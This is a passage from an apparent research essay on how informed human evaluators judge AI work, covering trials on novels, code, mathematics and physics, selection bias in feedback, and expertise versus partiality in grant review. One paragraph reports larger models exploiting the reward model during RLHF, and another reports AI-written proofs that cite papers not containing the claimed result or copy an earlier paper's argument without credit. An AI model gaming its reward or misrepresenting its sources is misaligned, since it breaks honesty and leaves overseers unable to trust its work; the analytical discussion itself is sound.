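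In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Again, none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. As in the maintainers' trial, grading by hand revealed a difference that the benchmarks did not show. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

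No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also applied its own standards, and another employer might accept a cluttered chart that Epoch's designers would reject. The scores therefore measure how well the models would do at Epoch and are only a rough guide to office work in general.

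### Mathematicians who had already solved the problem

A scientist who has solved a problem but not published the solution is unusually well placed to test an AI, because the scientist knows the answer and the AI can't look it up. *First Proof* (2026) took this approach in February with ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The organisers posted encrypted answers online and let anyone try the questions, but did not formally grade the attempts.

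For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves and organised the grading like journal peer review. They asked mathematicians for new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. An expert suggested by each problem's author checked the human proof. The mathematicians also tried their problems on several models, none of which solved any of the ten problems the organisers chose. The official test covered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built around public models.

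The authors suggested people who knew the field to grade the AI's proofs, rather than grading the proofs themselves. Thirty agreed to referee, three for each problem. Over two days at Harvard, they judged 39 proofs under code names such as Ocelot and Badger, with two or three referees per proof. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then combined the reports into one decision.

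Referees could rate a proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Some were unsure how to tell minor from major revisions, so the organisers told them to count a gap as minor if they were confident that a mathematician who knew the area could fix it and they saw no need to check the correction. To apply this test, a referee has to know how hard a gap would be to fix, as well as spot it.

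For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress. All the systems used models that were public by May 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

The referees noticed problems that are hard to see without knowing the field. AI proofs often gave the routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest one, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Some cited papers that did not contain the result. Several proofs for a problem set by Richard Schwartz followed one of his earlier papers almost line by line, including his own terms and the letters in his diagrams, without citing it. Only someone who knew that paper could tell how little of the argument was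 new, though anyone competent could have checked the logic.

Schwartz had thought beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that one who didn't know it might work for years. The three systems that solved the problem adapted that proof.

People who know a problem best can still misjudge it. The mathematicians who wrote a problem in computability theory had taken several days to find their example, but a referee remarked that an expert in closely related work could have done it in a few hours. The organisers also could not have graded the entries by comparing them with an author's proof, because other proofs were possible. The unexpected solution to the problem about random processes would have failed such a comparison.

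### When the experts' answers are wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 problems that physicists supplied from current research. Each problem has a definite answer, so the study didn't need referees. Some physicists used unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The researchers converted the answers to numbers and scored the AI's final answers automatically.

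One problem gives a rough measure of how much time prior context saves. The task was to redo a known black hole calculation in four dimensions instead of five. An author of the original paper needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI, other experts with the right background would have taken several days, because they would first have had to reconstruct the old calculation.

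GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, for under $3 each. Several of its correct answers had first seemed wrong because the original solutions contained subtle errors, which the researchers found when they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had set those problems. In every case, the physicist's corrected solution agreed with the AI's.

This is fairly strong evidence that the AI was right, because two people or machines are unlikely to reach the same long number through different mistakes. The evidence would be weaker if the physicists could see the AI's answer while looking for their error. The researchers also looked again only when the answers disagreed, so if a physicist and the AI had made the same mistake, the AI's answer would have been marked correct and nobody would have noticed.

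Other collections of questions contain many more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), expert auditors of physics benchmarks found faults in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test written by experts. When they removed those questions, the average score of the model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. In a smaller set of questions on condensed matter, also written by experts, they found errors in 30 of 50.

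As models improve, disagreement with an expert becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose an expert answers 94% of problems correctly and a model 98%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 8% of problems, and the model will be right in about three quarters of those cases. A developer who trained the model on the expert's verdicts without checking them would usually penalise correct answers when the two disagreed. It would be safer to ask both to show their working when they disagree.

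The one problem that no model solved also depended on what its author knew. The author started with an equation, produced a curve from it, and asked for an equation that would give that curve. Chandra and colleagues point out that whoever writes such a problem has information that the solver lacks. They concede that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so a failure here is weak evidence of a model's ability in physics.

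### The missing comparison

People with prior context played different parts in these trials, and they did not always judge the AI's work themselves.

| Trial | Who had prior context | What they contributed | Who or what judged the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FABLES* | Readers of the novels | Verdicts, reasons and quotations | The same readers |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Readers of the novels | True and false claims | Comparison with the readers' labels |
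| Maintainers' trial | Maintainers of the projects | Decisions to accept or reject | The same maintainers, after automated tests |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's staff | Tasks and standards | Epoch, by hand |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | Authors of the problems | Problems, proofs and names of referees | Other experts in the field |
| Chandra and colleagues | Authors of the problems | Problems and answers | A program |

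None of the trials gave the same work to a matched group of evaluators who were new to it, so none can show how much prior context improved the verdicts. The maintainers' trial came closest, because the same researchers had earlier reviewed AI code themselves without being maintainers. But that earlier review covered only 18 tasks and one model, and the human versions of those changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later trial. A difference between the two sets of verdicts could therefore come from the code as easily as from the reviewers.

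People who already knew the material also tended to be more skilled. A scikit-learn maintainer is an experienced programmer, and people who read new novels for pleasure may be more careful readers than those who don't, so simply comparing them with newcomers would mix the effects of prior knowledge and skill.

Most of the trials had no independent record of the truth. In *FABLES*, a claim counted as unfaithful if a reader marked it so. This is reasonable for measuring models, but it leaves no way to measure how accurate the readers were. Chandra and colleagues discovered their experts' mistakes only because someone could redo the calculations.

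Swapping books between readers would deal with both problems. Each of the 14 *FABLES* readers could have judged summaries of one book from their own list and one from somebody else's, with known errors planted in both. Every reader would then have known one book but not the other, so differences in skill would cancel out. If each book also went to one person who had read it and one who hadn't, differences between the books would cancel out too. At the rates the readers earned, paying each of them to read and judge one unfamiliar book would have cost between about $4,400 and $5,900, roughly doubling the cost of the study.

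The same design would work for code. The pytest and Sphinx maintainers could also have reviewed changes to each other's projects. Both are experienced open-source maintainers, so if each caught more planted faults in their own project than in the other's, knowledge of the project would be the most likely reason.

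## Who is missing from the pool of informed evaluators

Swapping books or projects between evaluators would show what prior context adds, but only for material that somebody already knows. Informed evaluators may also differ from the other people whose opinions a developer wants. Selection bias can enter at three steps.

Some tasks have no informed evaluators, such as judging a manuscript that no one has read yet or a program whose developers have all left. Even when material is well known, the available evaluators may cover only part of it. In the 2026 trial of AI-written fixes, the maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

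The people who know the material are mostly those who stayed with it. Readers who gave up on a novel halfway can't check a summary of its ending. A project's maintainers don't include people who never joined or developers who left because they disliked its design, and those who remain may be more forgiving of that design.

Finally, only some of the people who could judge the AI's work do so. A maintainer with free time may answer a researcher's email while an overworked one ignores it. A reminder might get the overworked maintainer to reply, but reminders can't help if the material is a book that nobody has read.

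### How a small imbalance distorts the average

Statisticians can write the resulting error exactly:

E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1).

Y is the verdict a person would give if asked, here 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "dissatisfied". S is 1 if the developer receives that person's verdict and 0 if not. E[Y] is the average verdict of everyone, which is the share of people who are satisfied. E[Y | S = 1] is the average among people whose verdicts the developer receives, and P(S = 1) is the share of people in that group. Cov(Y, S), the covariance of Y and S, equals E[YS] − E[Y] × P(S = 1). It is positive if satisfied people are more likely to respond, negative if less likely, and zero if satisfaction and responding are unrelated.

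Suppose a program has a million users and half are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied users respond, the developer hears from 5,000 satisfied users and 15,000 dissatisfied ones, so measured satisfaction is 25%. In the formula, E[YS] is 0.005 and P(S = 1) is 0.02, so the covariance is 0.005 − 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.005. Dividing by 0.02 gives −0.25, which means the responses understate satisfaction by 25 percentage points.

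Collecting more responses doesn't help if they arrive in the same proportions. If reminders doubled both response rates, measured satisfaction would still be 25%. The usual 95% confidence interval for 20,000 responses runs from about 24.4% to 25.6%, so the wrong answer would look very precise. In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer.

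Meng writes the same error as the product of three numbers,

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between Y and S, f is the share of people who respond, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. In the example, ρ is only about −0.07, which many researchers would dismiss as negligible. But with a response rate of 2% the square root is 7, and σ is 0.5, so the product is again −0.25. Meng calculated that a huge self-selected sample of voters in the 2016 US presidential election was worth a simple random sample of about 400 people, 99.98% fewer. The 20,000 responses in the example are worth even less. A random sample of four users would have a typical error of 25 points too.

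Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that this framework is suited only to estimating a level, such as the share of people who are satisfied. Developers often want to know which of two versions is better. If true satisfaction rose from 50% to 60% and the response rates stayed the same, measured satisfaction would rise from 25% to 33%. Both measured figures would be too low, but the developer would correctly conclude that the program had improved. The comparison would fail if the missing people preferred the other version, as beginners might if only experienced users responded.

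Missing people hardly matter if everyone would give the same verdict, because the covariance in the formula is then zero no matter who responds. Karpinska and colleagues' readers agreed on 97% of claims about what happened in a novel, so it makes little difference which readers a developer finds for questions like those. Whether a summary is good is more a matter of taste, so the choice of readers could matter a great deal for that question.

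### Who rates products online

Online ratings come from people who choose both what to judge and whether to judge it. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the average Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books. They expected an author's fans to buy a new book first and to like it more than later readers would. Average ratings fell over time for 71% of the books and rose for 18%. A curve fitted to all the books starts at about 4.3 stars and settles near 3.9, with half of the fall in the first four or five weeks.

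Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which friends of the author might have written, made almost no difference to the fall in ratings. The fall was more common among authors who had published more books and so probably had more fans waiting. This suggests that fans wrote many of the early reviews, although later reviewers who wanted to dispute the early praise could also have lowered the ratings.

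Other readers didn't fully account for the early fans' enthusiasm. For 427 books, the average rating dipped below its eventual level before recovering, typically between the sixth and nineteenth weeks. Li and Hitt attribute the dip to people buying books because of glowing early reviews and then disliking them.

In a separate experiment, everybody in a group had to review the same music CD, whether or not they would have bought it. Most ratings fell in the middle of the scale. Only 3% of the group gave the CD five stars and 7% gave it one. On Amazon, the same CD had mostly five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. The researchers attributed the difference to people buying what they expect to like, and to buyers with moderate opinions seldom posting them.

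The second habit isn't universal. According to *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* (2016), customers of the film rental company Blockbuster had a 0.32 probability of posting a review if satisfied, 0.23 if indifferent and 0.06 if unsatisfied. If the three groups were the same size, satisfied customers would write 52% of the reviews and unsatisfied ones 10%. Unlike in the example above, the unhappy customers were the least likely to respond. A developer who trains on users' ratings therefore can't assume that the people who respond are harsher or kinder than the rest.

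### Annotators from the community concerned

Research on hate speech and online threats compares insiders with outsiders more directly. The posts are short, but a reader may need prior context to understand them, such as knowledge of a neighbourhood, a dialect or a shared history.

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, had two Chicago residents and two social work students label 1,851 tweets that contained images and were posted by young people with links to gangs. The residents knew the area and its gangs, while the students had studied its history and rivalries and spent a week following some of the young people's accounts. The residents labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, while the students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% that way.

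Interviews explained some of the gap between the residents and the students. The residents could tell a hand sign that shows membership of a gang from one that insults it. They recognised a drawing of local rappers who had been killed, and a kind of card that people make in prison. Hand gestures had no significant effect on whether a student called a tweet aggressive, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed that the gestures mattered. The two groups mostly agreed on whether a tweet expressed loss or showed drug use.

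Knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues point out that a missed threat could lead to the death of someone the residents knew, which would make them quick to see aggression, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing a stereotype. The residents also differed from each other. A violence prevention organisation had picked them both, one from its own staff, and a gang member might have read the same tweets differently.

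*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also found that the annotator's background made a difference. It collected 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group it discussed and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but they tended to underestimate the harm in posts about Asian people.

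*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared how hateful people found posts targeting their own group with how hateful others found the same posts. Ratings differed significantly for 16 of 29 characteristics, such as being elderly or Mormon. Group members saw more hate than outsiders in ten of these cases and less in six, so no single correction, such as lowering outsiders' ratings by a fixed amount, would work for every group.

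Insiders can also disagree so much that a few can't speak for the rest. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of three communities about posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.15 for a slur against gay people, 0.06 for one against Black people and 0.21 for one against women. The posts gave little sign of who had written them or why, so some of this disagreement may reflect missing information.

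All three steps of selection appear in these studies. *ModelCitizens* covers only eight of the 13 groups in its source material, chosen partly because the recruitment platform Prolific had enough members of each. *AfriHate* (2025) reports that the usual platforms had no annotators for African languages, so the researchers recruited and trained native speakers themselves. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for people in AI, which most members of the three communities have never joined. Of the 54 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 21 finished the task. Chance and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative.

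### Novels that the model also knows

Famous books have plenty of informed readers, but AI models have usually met those books in training as well. Both are true of *NovelQA*, a test of how well models answer questions about long novels. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) recruited mostly English literature students and let them choose novels they had already read. The students wrote questions on 89 novels for about $3,500 in total, and 2,305 of the questions passed checking. Readers who knew a novel could also grade a model's short answers to the questions about it in under half an hour.

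Wang and colleagues then asked models the questions without showing them the novels. On four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-4 scored 60.94% without the text and 71.80% with it. The researchers had to cut off the ends of longer novels to fit GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens, so the full text might have helped more. When the models had to write their own answers, the text raised GPT-4's score from 34.30% to 46.88% and Claude 2.1's from 22.36% to 46.04%. Memory contributed a lot to the scores in both formats, and newer models may well remember more.

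This problem affects training as well as testing. An evaluator who approves an accurate summary of *Les Misérables* can't tell whether the model based it on the text or on memorized writing about the book. Rewarding such summaries could teach the model to rely on memorized material, which wouldn't help it summarize a manuscript that nobody has discussed.

*FABLES* used new novels to avoid books that models had seen in training, but this left a much smaller pool of readers. It is also a temporary solution, since a novel that is new today may be in the next model's training data. The mathematicians who set problems they had solved but not published avoided this trade-off. Companies could do something similar with internal reports and private code, although the employees who know this material may not be impartial about it.

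Even the check on *NovelQA*'s quality favoured popular books. To compare one reader's answers with another's, Wang and colleagues needed novels that at least two of their annotators had read. They found some because many of the annotators were students at the same university and had taken the same courses. On 100 questions about five such novels, the second readers chose the right option 97% of the time. Whether people would do as well on novels outside the curriculum is unknown.

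### Reweighting the verdicts that arrive

If a developer knows how likely each person was to respond, it can give more weight to responses from people who were less likely to respond. In *inverse probability weighting*, each verdict counts 1/p times, where p is that person's probability of responding. In the million-user example, a response from a satisfied user counts 100 times and one from a dissatisfied user about 33 times. The 5,000 satisfied and 15,000 dissatisfied respondents then each represent 500,000 users, so the estimate is the correct 50%. *De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* applied this method to the Blockbuster reviews.

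Finding p is difficult. In the example, it depends on whether a user is satisfied, which the developer doesn't know for the 98% who didn't respond. The developer could instead estimate p from something it knows about every user, such as how often they use the program. This removes the bias only if, among people who use the program equally often, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Statisticians call this condition *missing at random*. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that selection bias remains when the chance of recording an answer depends on the unrecorded answers.

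Pollsters have far more experience than AI developers in correcting for people who don't respond, and they still get it wrong. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found non-response bias in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, even though the pollsters had matched their sample to the population. A developer may do better by picking a few hundred users at random from those who don't give feedback and paying them enough that nearly all answer.

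Weighting cannot help when p is zero, because a novel with no readers has no verdict to weight. A novel with one willing reader might receive a very large weight, which would make the result depend heavily on that person's opinion.

When a project doesn't reply, a developer can't tell from the silence alone whether the project has busy maintainers or none at all. Web surveys have the same problem. *Undercoverage and nonresponse in web surveys* notes that without a list of the whole population, researchers can't separate people they failed to reach from people who refused. A developer has a list of its own tasks, so it can at least count those that received no verdict.

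The share of documents that have informed evaluators limits how precisely the overall approval rate can be known. Suppose informed evaluators exist for 60% of a developer's documents and approve 80% of the summaries they see. The true approval rate could be anywhere from 48% (0.6 × 80%), if all the remaining summaries are bad, to 88%, if they are all good. More verdicts on the covered documents would not narrow this range.

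To narrow the range, the developer has to pay people to learn some of the uncovered material. It should choose the documents at random, so that the correlation between a document being chosen and its summary being good stays close to zero. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that volunteer samples don't guarantee this. If a document takes 40 hours to learn and its summary takes one hour to check, having one person judge each of 20 summaries would take 820 hours. If these new evaluators approved 16 of the 20, the margin of error for the uncovered documents would be about 18 points either way. Those documents make up 40% of the total, so they would add about 7 points either way to the uncertainty of the overall figure. The range would shrink from 40 points wide to about 14, provided the new evaluators had learned the material well enough to judge the summaries.

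### Whether training carries over to the rest

A developer training a model may not need ratings for every kind of document. Wei Dai's optimistic guess was that Gemini 1.5 had learned from raters who knew a narrow range of material and then behaved well on other long inputs.

Training on familiar material plausibly carries over to unfamiliar material when the faults look the same in both. A model that has learned not to invent events in summaries of well-known novels may also avoid inventing them in a summary of an unread manuscript. Meta's experience with Llama 3 supports this idea, since training on preferences about short inputs did not harm performance on long ones.

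Some of what informed evaluators teach a model applies only to the material they know. Scikit-learn's maintainers can teach a model their project's conventions, which may be wrong for another program. Material that has informed evaluators may also be easier to work with. A project with active maintainers probably has better tests and documentation than an abandoned one, so a model trained on it could learn to depend on good tests and documentation.

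Dai later grew less confident. Someone who said they had worked on early RLHF for Gemini had reported that larger models exploited the reward model more, so developers had to keep collecting new preferences. Dai took this as a sign that such training doesn't generalise well to new situations. Another commenter replied that the two problems are largely separate. During training, the algorithm favours any answer that scores well, including answers that fool the reward model, whereas nothing has selected an unfamiliar document for its power to mislead. The reply weakens the report as evidence about new documents, but it doesn't show that models handle them well.

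Suvarna and colleagues trained a model on group members' ratings. It beat the best existing system by 5.5% on new posts and by 9% on posts shown as part of a conversation, so members' judgements carried over to posts the model had not seen. But the same eight groups appeared in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do on the five groups left out. Training on seven groups and testing on the eighth would begin to test this.

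*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether the ability to detect false statements in summaries of novels carries over from shorter texts to longer ones. The training examples use 16,000 or 32,000 tokens of text, while the test also includes texts of 64,000 and 100,000. A detector that did well on the longest texts would have generalized beyond its training lengths, but not to material that nobody knew, because the benchmark's creators relied on people's summaries of every chapter or passage.

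Any such experiment needs trustworthy verdicts on the material left out of training. It is easy to hold out some of the documents that informed evaluators have judged, but people had already read those documents, and the model may have memorized them. The 20 uncovered documents that fresh evaluators studied would make a better test, as long as the developer kept them out of training.

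## Insiders know more and favour their own

People who know some material well often care what happens to it. A maintainer may want to accept an AI agent's change because it adds a feature they have long asked for, or reject it because it replaces code they wrote. *Partiality* is an evaluator's preference for or against a piece of work for reasons other than its quality. A developer could reduce partiality by choosing evaluators with no connection to the material, but those evaluators would usually know less about it.

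The economist Danielle Li measured this trade-off using 93,558 applications for medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists judge other scientists' proposals (*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, 2017).

### A model of biased advice

In Li's model, a reviewer advises a committee on whether to fund an application. Nobody knows the application's true quality, Q*. The committee gains Q* if it funds the application and U if it uses the money elsewhere. U is more than the average application is worth, so without advice the committee would fund nothing.

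The reviewer sees a signal of the application's quality, and this signal is more precise if the application is in the reviewer's own area. On other people's areas, the reviewer wants what the committee wants. On their own, they gain Q* + B if the committee funds the application. B is a personal benefit, such as more attention for the reviewer's field. The reviewer then recommends funding whenever

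E(Q* | signal) > U − B.

The left-hand side is the quality the reviewer expects after reading the application. An unbiased reviewer would require it to exceed U, but a reviewer with a positive B accepts a lower expected quality. The committee knows this but can't check the recommendation. It follows the advice as long as the recommended applications are worth more than U on average, even though some are worth less. When B passes a certain threshold, the average no longer exceeds U, and the committee ignores the reviewer, however much the reviewer knows.

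Suppose that a specialist's estimates of quality are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that U is 60. An unbiased specialist recommends the 40% of applications above 60. These are worth 80 on average, or 20 more than U, so the advice gains the committee 0.4 × 20 = 8 points per application. With a bias of 20, the specialist recommends everything above 40, and the gain falls to 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. In general the gain is

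8 − B²/200,

which reaches zero at B = 40, the threshold in this example.

An outsider knows less, so their estimates stay closer to the average of 50. If those estimates are spread evenly between 30 and 70, an unbiased outsider recommends the top quarter, worth 65 on average, and the gain is only 1.25 points. The committee would do better with the specialist until the specialist's bias reached about 37. With different numbers, the outsider could become the better choice at a much smaller bias, so answering the question requires data.

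B can also be negative if the reviewer sees the applicant as a rival. A specialist with a bias of −20 recommends only applications above 80, and the gain is again 6 points. The committee's losses now come from rejecting good work rather than from funding weak work.

### How Li separated knowledge from favour

If committees fund more applicants whose work is close to a reviewer's, this doesn't prove that they are biased. Reviewers can also speak more confidently for good work that they understand. But better information should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, while favouritism should help both. Li's equation, without its control variables, is

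chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness.

Here c measures bias and d measures the extra information that close reviewers have.

To estimate this, Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished, and may publish it even if they get no grant. Li looked for papers that the applicant published within a year of the review and that shared at least four significant words with the application's title, then counted citations to those papers. A year is usually too short for the grant to have affected the results.

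Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists tend to cite good work, however, so closeness might reflect quality that the citation count had missed. Li got around this by using the committees' division into "permanent" and temporary members. According to an earlier draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a committee typically had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups had similar scientific records, but permanent members had more influence.

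Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers but different numbers of permanent members. Suppose one permanent member has cited Ana's work and one temporary member has cited Ben's. Ana and Ben are probably about equally good, but the reviewer who knows Ana's work has more say. The data support the assumption that their quality is similar. On Li's quality measure, applicants like Ana averaged 11.4 citations and applicants like Ben 10.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

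### What close reviewers added and cost

Committees funded 21.4% of applications on average. They were biased towards applicants whom their permanent members had cited. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points for reasons unrelated to quality.

Reviewers close to an applicant's work also made the committee more responsive to quality. An increase in quality of one standard deviation, or 51 citations, raised the chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points when one permanent member had cited the applicant, but by only 0.7 points when one temporary member had. By this estimate, being cited by one permanent member helped an applicant about as much as 51 extra citations helped an applicant cited only by a temporary member.

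Li also divided the applications into quarters by quality. Among applicants with unique names, whom Li could match to their papers most reliably, each close permanent member raised the chance of funding by 1.8 points in the top quarter and made no clear difference in the bottom one. Better information alone should have hurt the weakest applicants, so the result for the bottom quarter is what one would expect if favouritism roughly cancelled out that effect.

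Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like any other applicants. The outcome would have changed for about 2,500 applications, and committees would have funded 3% fewer applicants with such ties. The funded work would have earned about 3% fewer citations. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The calculation removes only the additional influence of permanent members, so it doesn't show how a committee with no close reviewers would have done.

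Citations measure how much other researchers used or discussed a paper, not whether it was correct or helped patients. A paper in a crowded field can also get more citations than an equally good one in a neglected field. If permanent members deliberately supported valuable work that attracts few citations, Li's method would count this as bias.

The measure is also very noisy. At least three quarters of the funded applications scored zero, because Li found either no matching paper or none with citations. For a 1999 grant on the parasite *Toxoplasma*, the method found only one of the three papers that later acknowledged the grant. Li used a strict rule to avoid counting unrelated papers, and looser rules gave similar results.

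Some evidence suggests that NIH reviewers recognise more than future citations. *How Effective is Peer Review?* (Li, 2015) found that, among funded applicants with similar records, a score that was better by one standard deviation predicted 16% more citations and 15% more patents that built on the research. The comparison covers all reviewers and only funded grants, so it can't show what close reviewers in particular contributed.

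The 3% also excludes the effect of bias on who applies. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li suggests that a "clubby" field may put off students from minority groups or rural institutions. Li told Love in an interview in *when the experts are biased* that people who expect biased reviewers may also put less effort into their applications.

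### Reviewers who were harsher on their own field

Two other studies found the opposite of favouritism. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 short proposals to score from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals and had no contact with one another.

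A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own work. The closest pairs of evaluator and proposal scored about 1.1 points lower than the most distant pairs, or 0.9 points after adjusting for some evaluators being stricter than others. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the gap did not arise simply because the closer proposals were worse.

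Boudreau and colleagues think specialists are harsher because they see more. Almost anyone can understand why a cure for a disease would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to notice that the proposed experiment won't work. If specialists' knowledge reveals more faults than merits, they will give lower scores on average.

Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that self-interest explained the low scores. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the evaluator's own expertise, whereas the researchers would have expected rivalry to produce an unusual response to the very closest ones. The effect did not change with the evaluator's seniority or the proposal's novelty. However, evaluators had little reason to fear rivals in this competition. They had published 101 papers on average, about ten times as many as the applicants, and the first-round prizes were only $2,500. The results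 are therefore weaker evidence about reviewers who compete with applicants for the same large grants.

The harsher scores could also have changed who won. Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals once by the closest evaluators' scores and once by everyone's average. A typical proposal moved by about 32 places between the two rankings, compared with about 50 if the rankings had been random. Some of this movement is noise, since an average of a few scores varies more than an average of 14. The researchers had no later record of the proposals' success, so they could not check directly which ranking was better.

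*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found a similar pattern when reviewers knew the applicants' names. The study analysed two reviews for each of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise on the topic more highly gave worse scores. Across the full range of expertise, the difference was 0.84 points on a five-point scale.

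The study was observational, and people who confidently call themselves experts may be stricter for other reasons. Nearly all the reviewers had relevant expertise, so the comparison is between specialists and near-specialists. The more expert pairs of reviewers didn't agree more about which applications deserved funding. Among applications whose average score put them in the top 15%, both reviewers had scored the application above the hypothetical funding line in only 33% of cases for the more expert pairs and 35% for the less expert ones.

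### Why closeness can push in either direction

The three studies measured different things:

| Study | Sign of closeness | Names visible? | Judgement | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Committee decision | Better chance of funding |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Similar keywords | No | Individual score | Lower score |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's stated expertise | Yes | Individual score | Lower score |

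Hiding names can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' study could see them and were still harsher on their own specialities. A more likely reason is that citing someone's work connects a reviewer to the person as well as the topic. A reviewer who has relied on an applicant's results may trust the applicant to fix a weakness in the plan, while one who only knows the topic sees the weakness without that reassurance.

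Gallo and colleagues' data offer some support for this. Expertise affected scores less when the reviewer was senior, and also when the applicant was. Senior scientists tend to know more people and have longer records, so knowledge of the applicant may have softened the criticism. But the researchers didn't measure personal ties, and they found no additional effect when both people were senior, although those pairs should be the most likely to know each other.

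A specialist on a committee may also find more faults in a proposal than anyone else and still argue for funding it, especially if the money would otherwise go to another field. NIH destroyed the individual scores after each meeting, so Li couldn't check whether reviewers close to the applicant's field had started out harsher.

Experts can favour their own field while giving honest opinions. *The Quality of Expertise* points out that people choose to study a question because they think it will be fruitful. Even if scientists as a whole judge the value of questions correctly on average, those who choose a particular question will tend to overrate it. A panel of such people will be too optimistic about the field.

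Rivalry, by contrast, makes insiders harsher. In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) studied a professional service firm in China where colleagues rated one another. They found that raters marked down coworkers who had met the objective requirements for promotion and so were most likely to get ahead of them. Insiders therefore seem most likely to be lenient when they benefit from the work's success or trust the person behind it, and severe when they compete with that person or understand the work's faults.

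For AI work, severity is often the easier problem. Developers frequently ask an evaluator to compare two answers about the same material, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. If a specialist takes one point off everything in their field, then

(r(A) − 1) − (r(B) − 1) = r(A) − r(B),

and the preference stays the same. A bias towards one kind of answer doesn't cancel out. A maintainer who dislikes a certain programming style will mark down whichever answer uses it, and hiding which model wrote the answers won't help.

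Evaluators' severity matters when different people score different work. A model that writes for a field with many specialists could look worse than an equally good one that writes for a field with few. A developer can reduce this problem by having the same evaluators score both models, or by including human work on the same material for comparison, as the researchers did in the maintainers' trial.

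### Editors who publish their colleagues

Journal editors choose papers by people they know, and researchers can later count how many citations those papers receive. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014), in *Networks and Productivity*, studied more than 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals. An editor's university colleagues published about twice as many papers in the journal while the editor was in office as they did at other times.

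These papers attracted more citations on average than others in the same journals, although favouritism alone should have lowered their standard. The editors may have known which colleagues had good work in progress and persuaded them to submit it. As in Li's study, personal ties brought information as well as a possible conflict of interest. The average could still include some weak papers that editors accepted as favours, and it leaves out any better papers from strangers that the journals had no room for.

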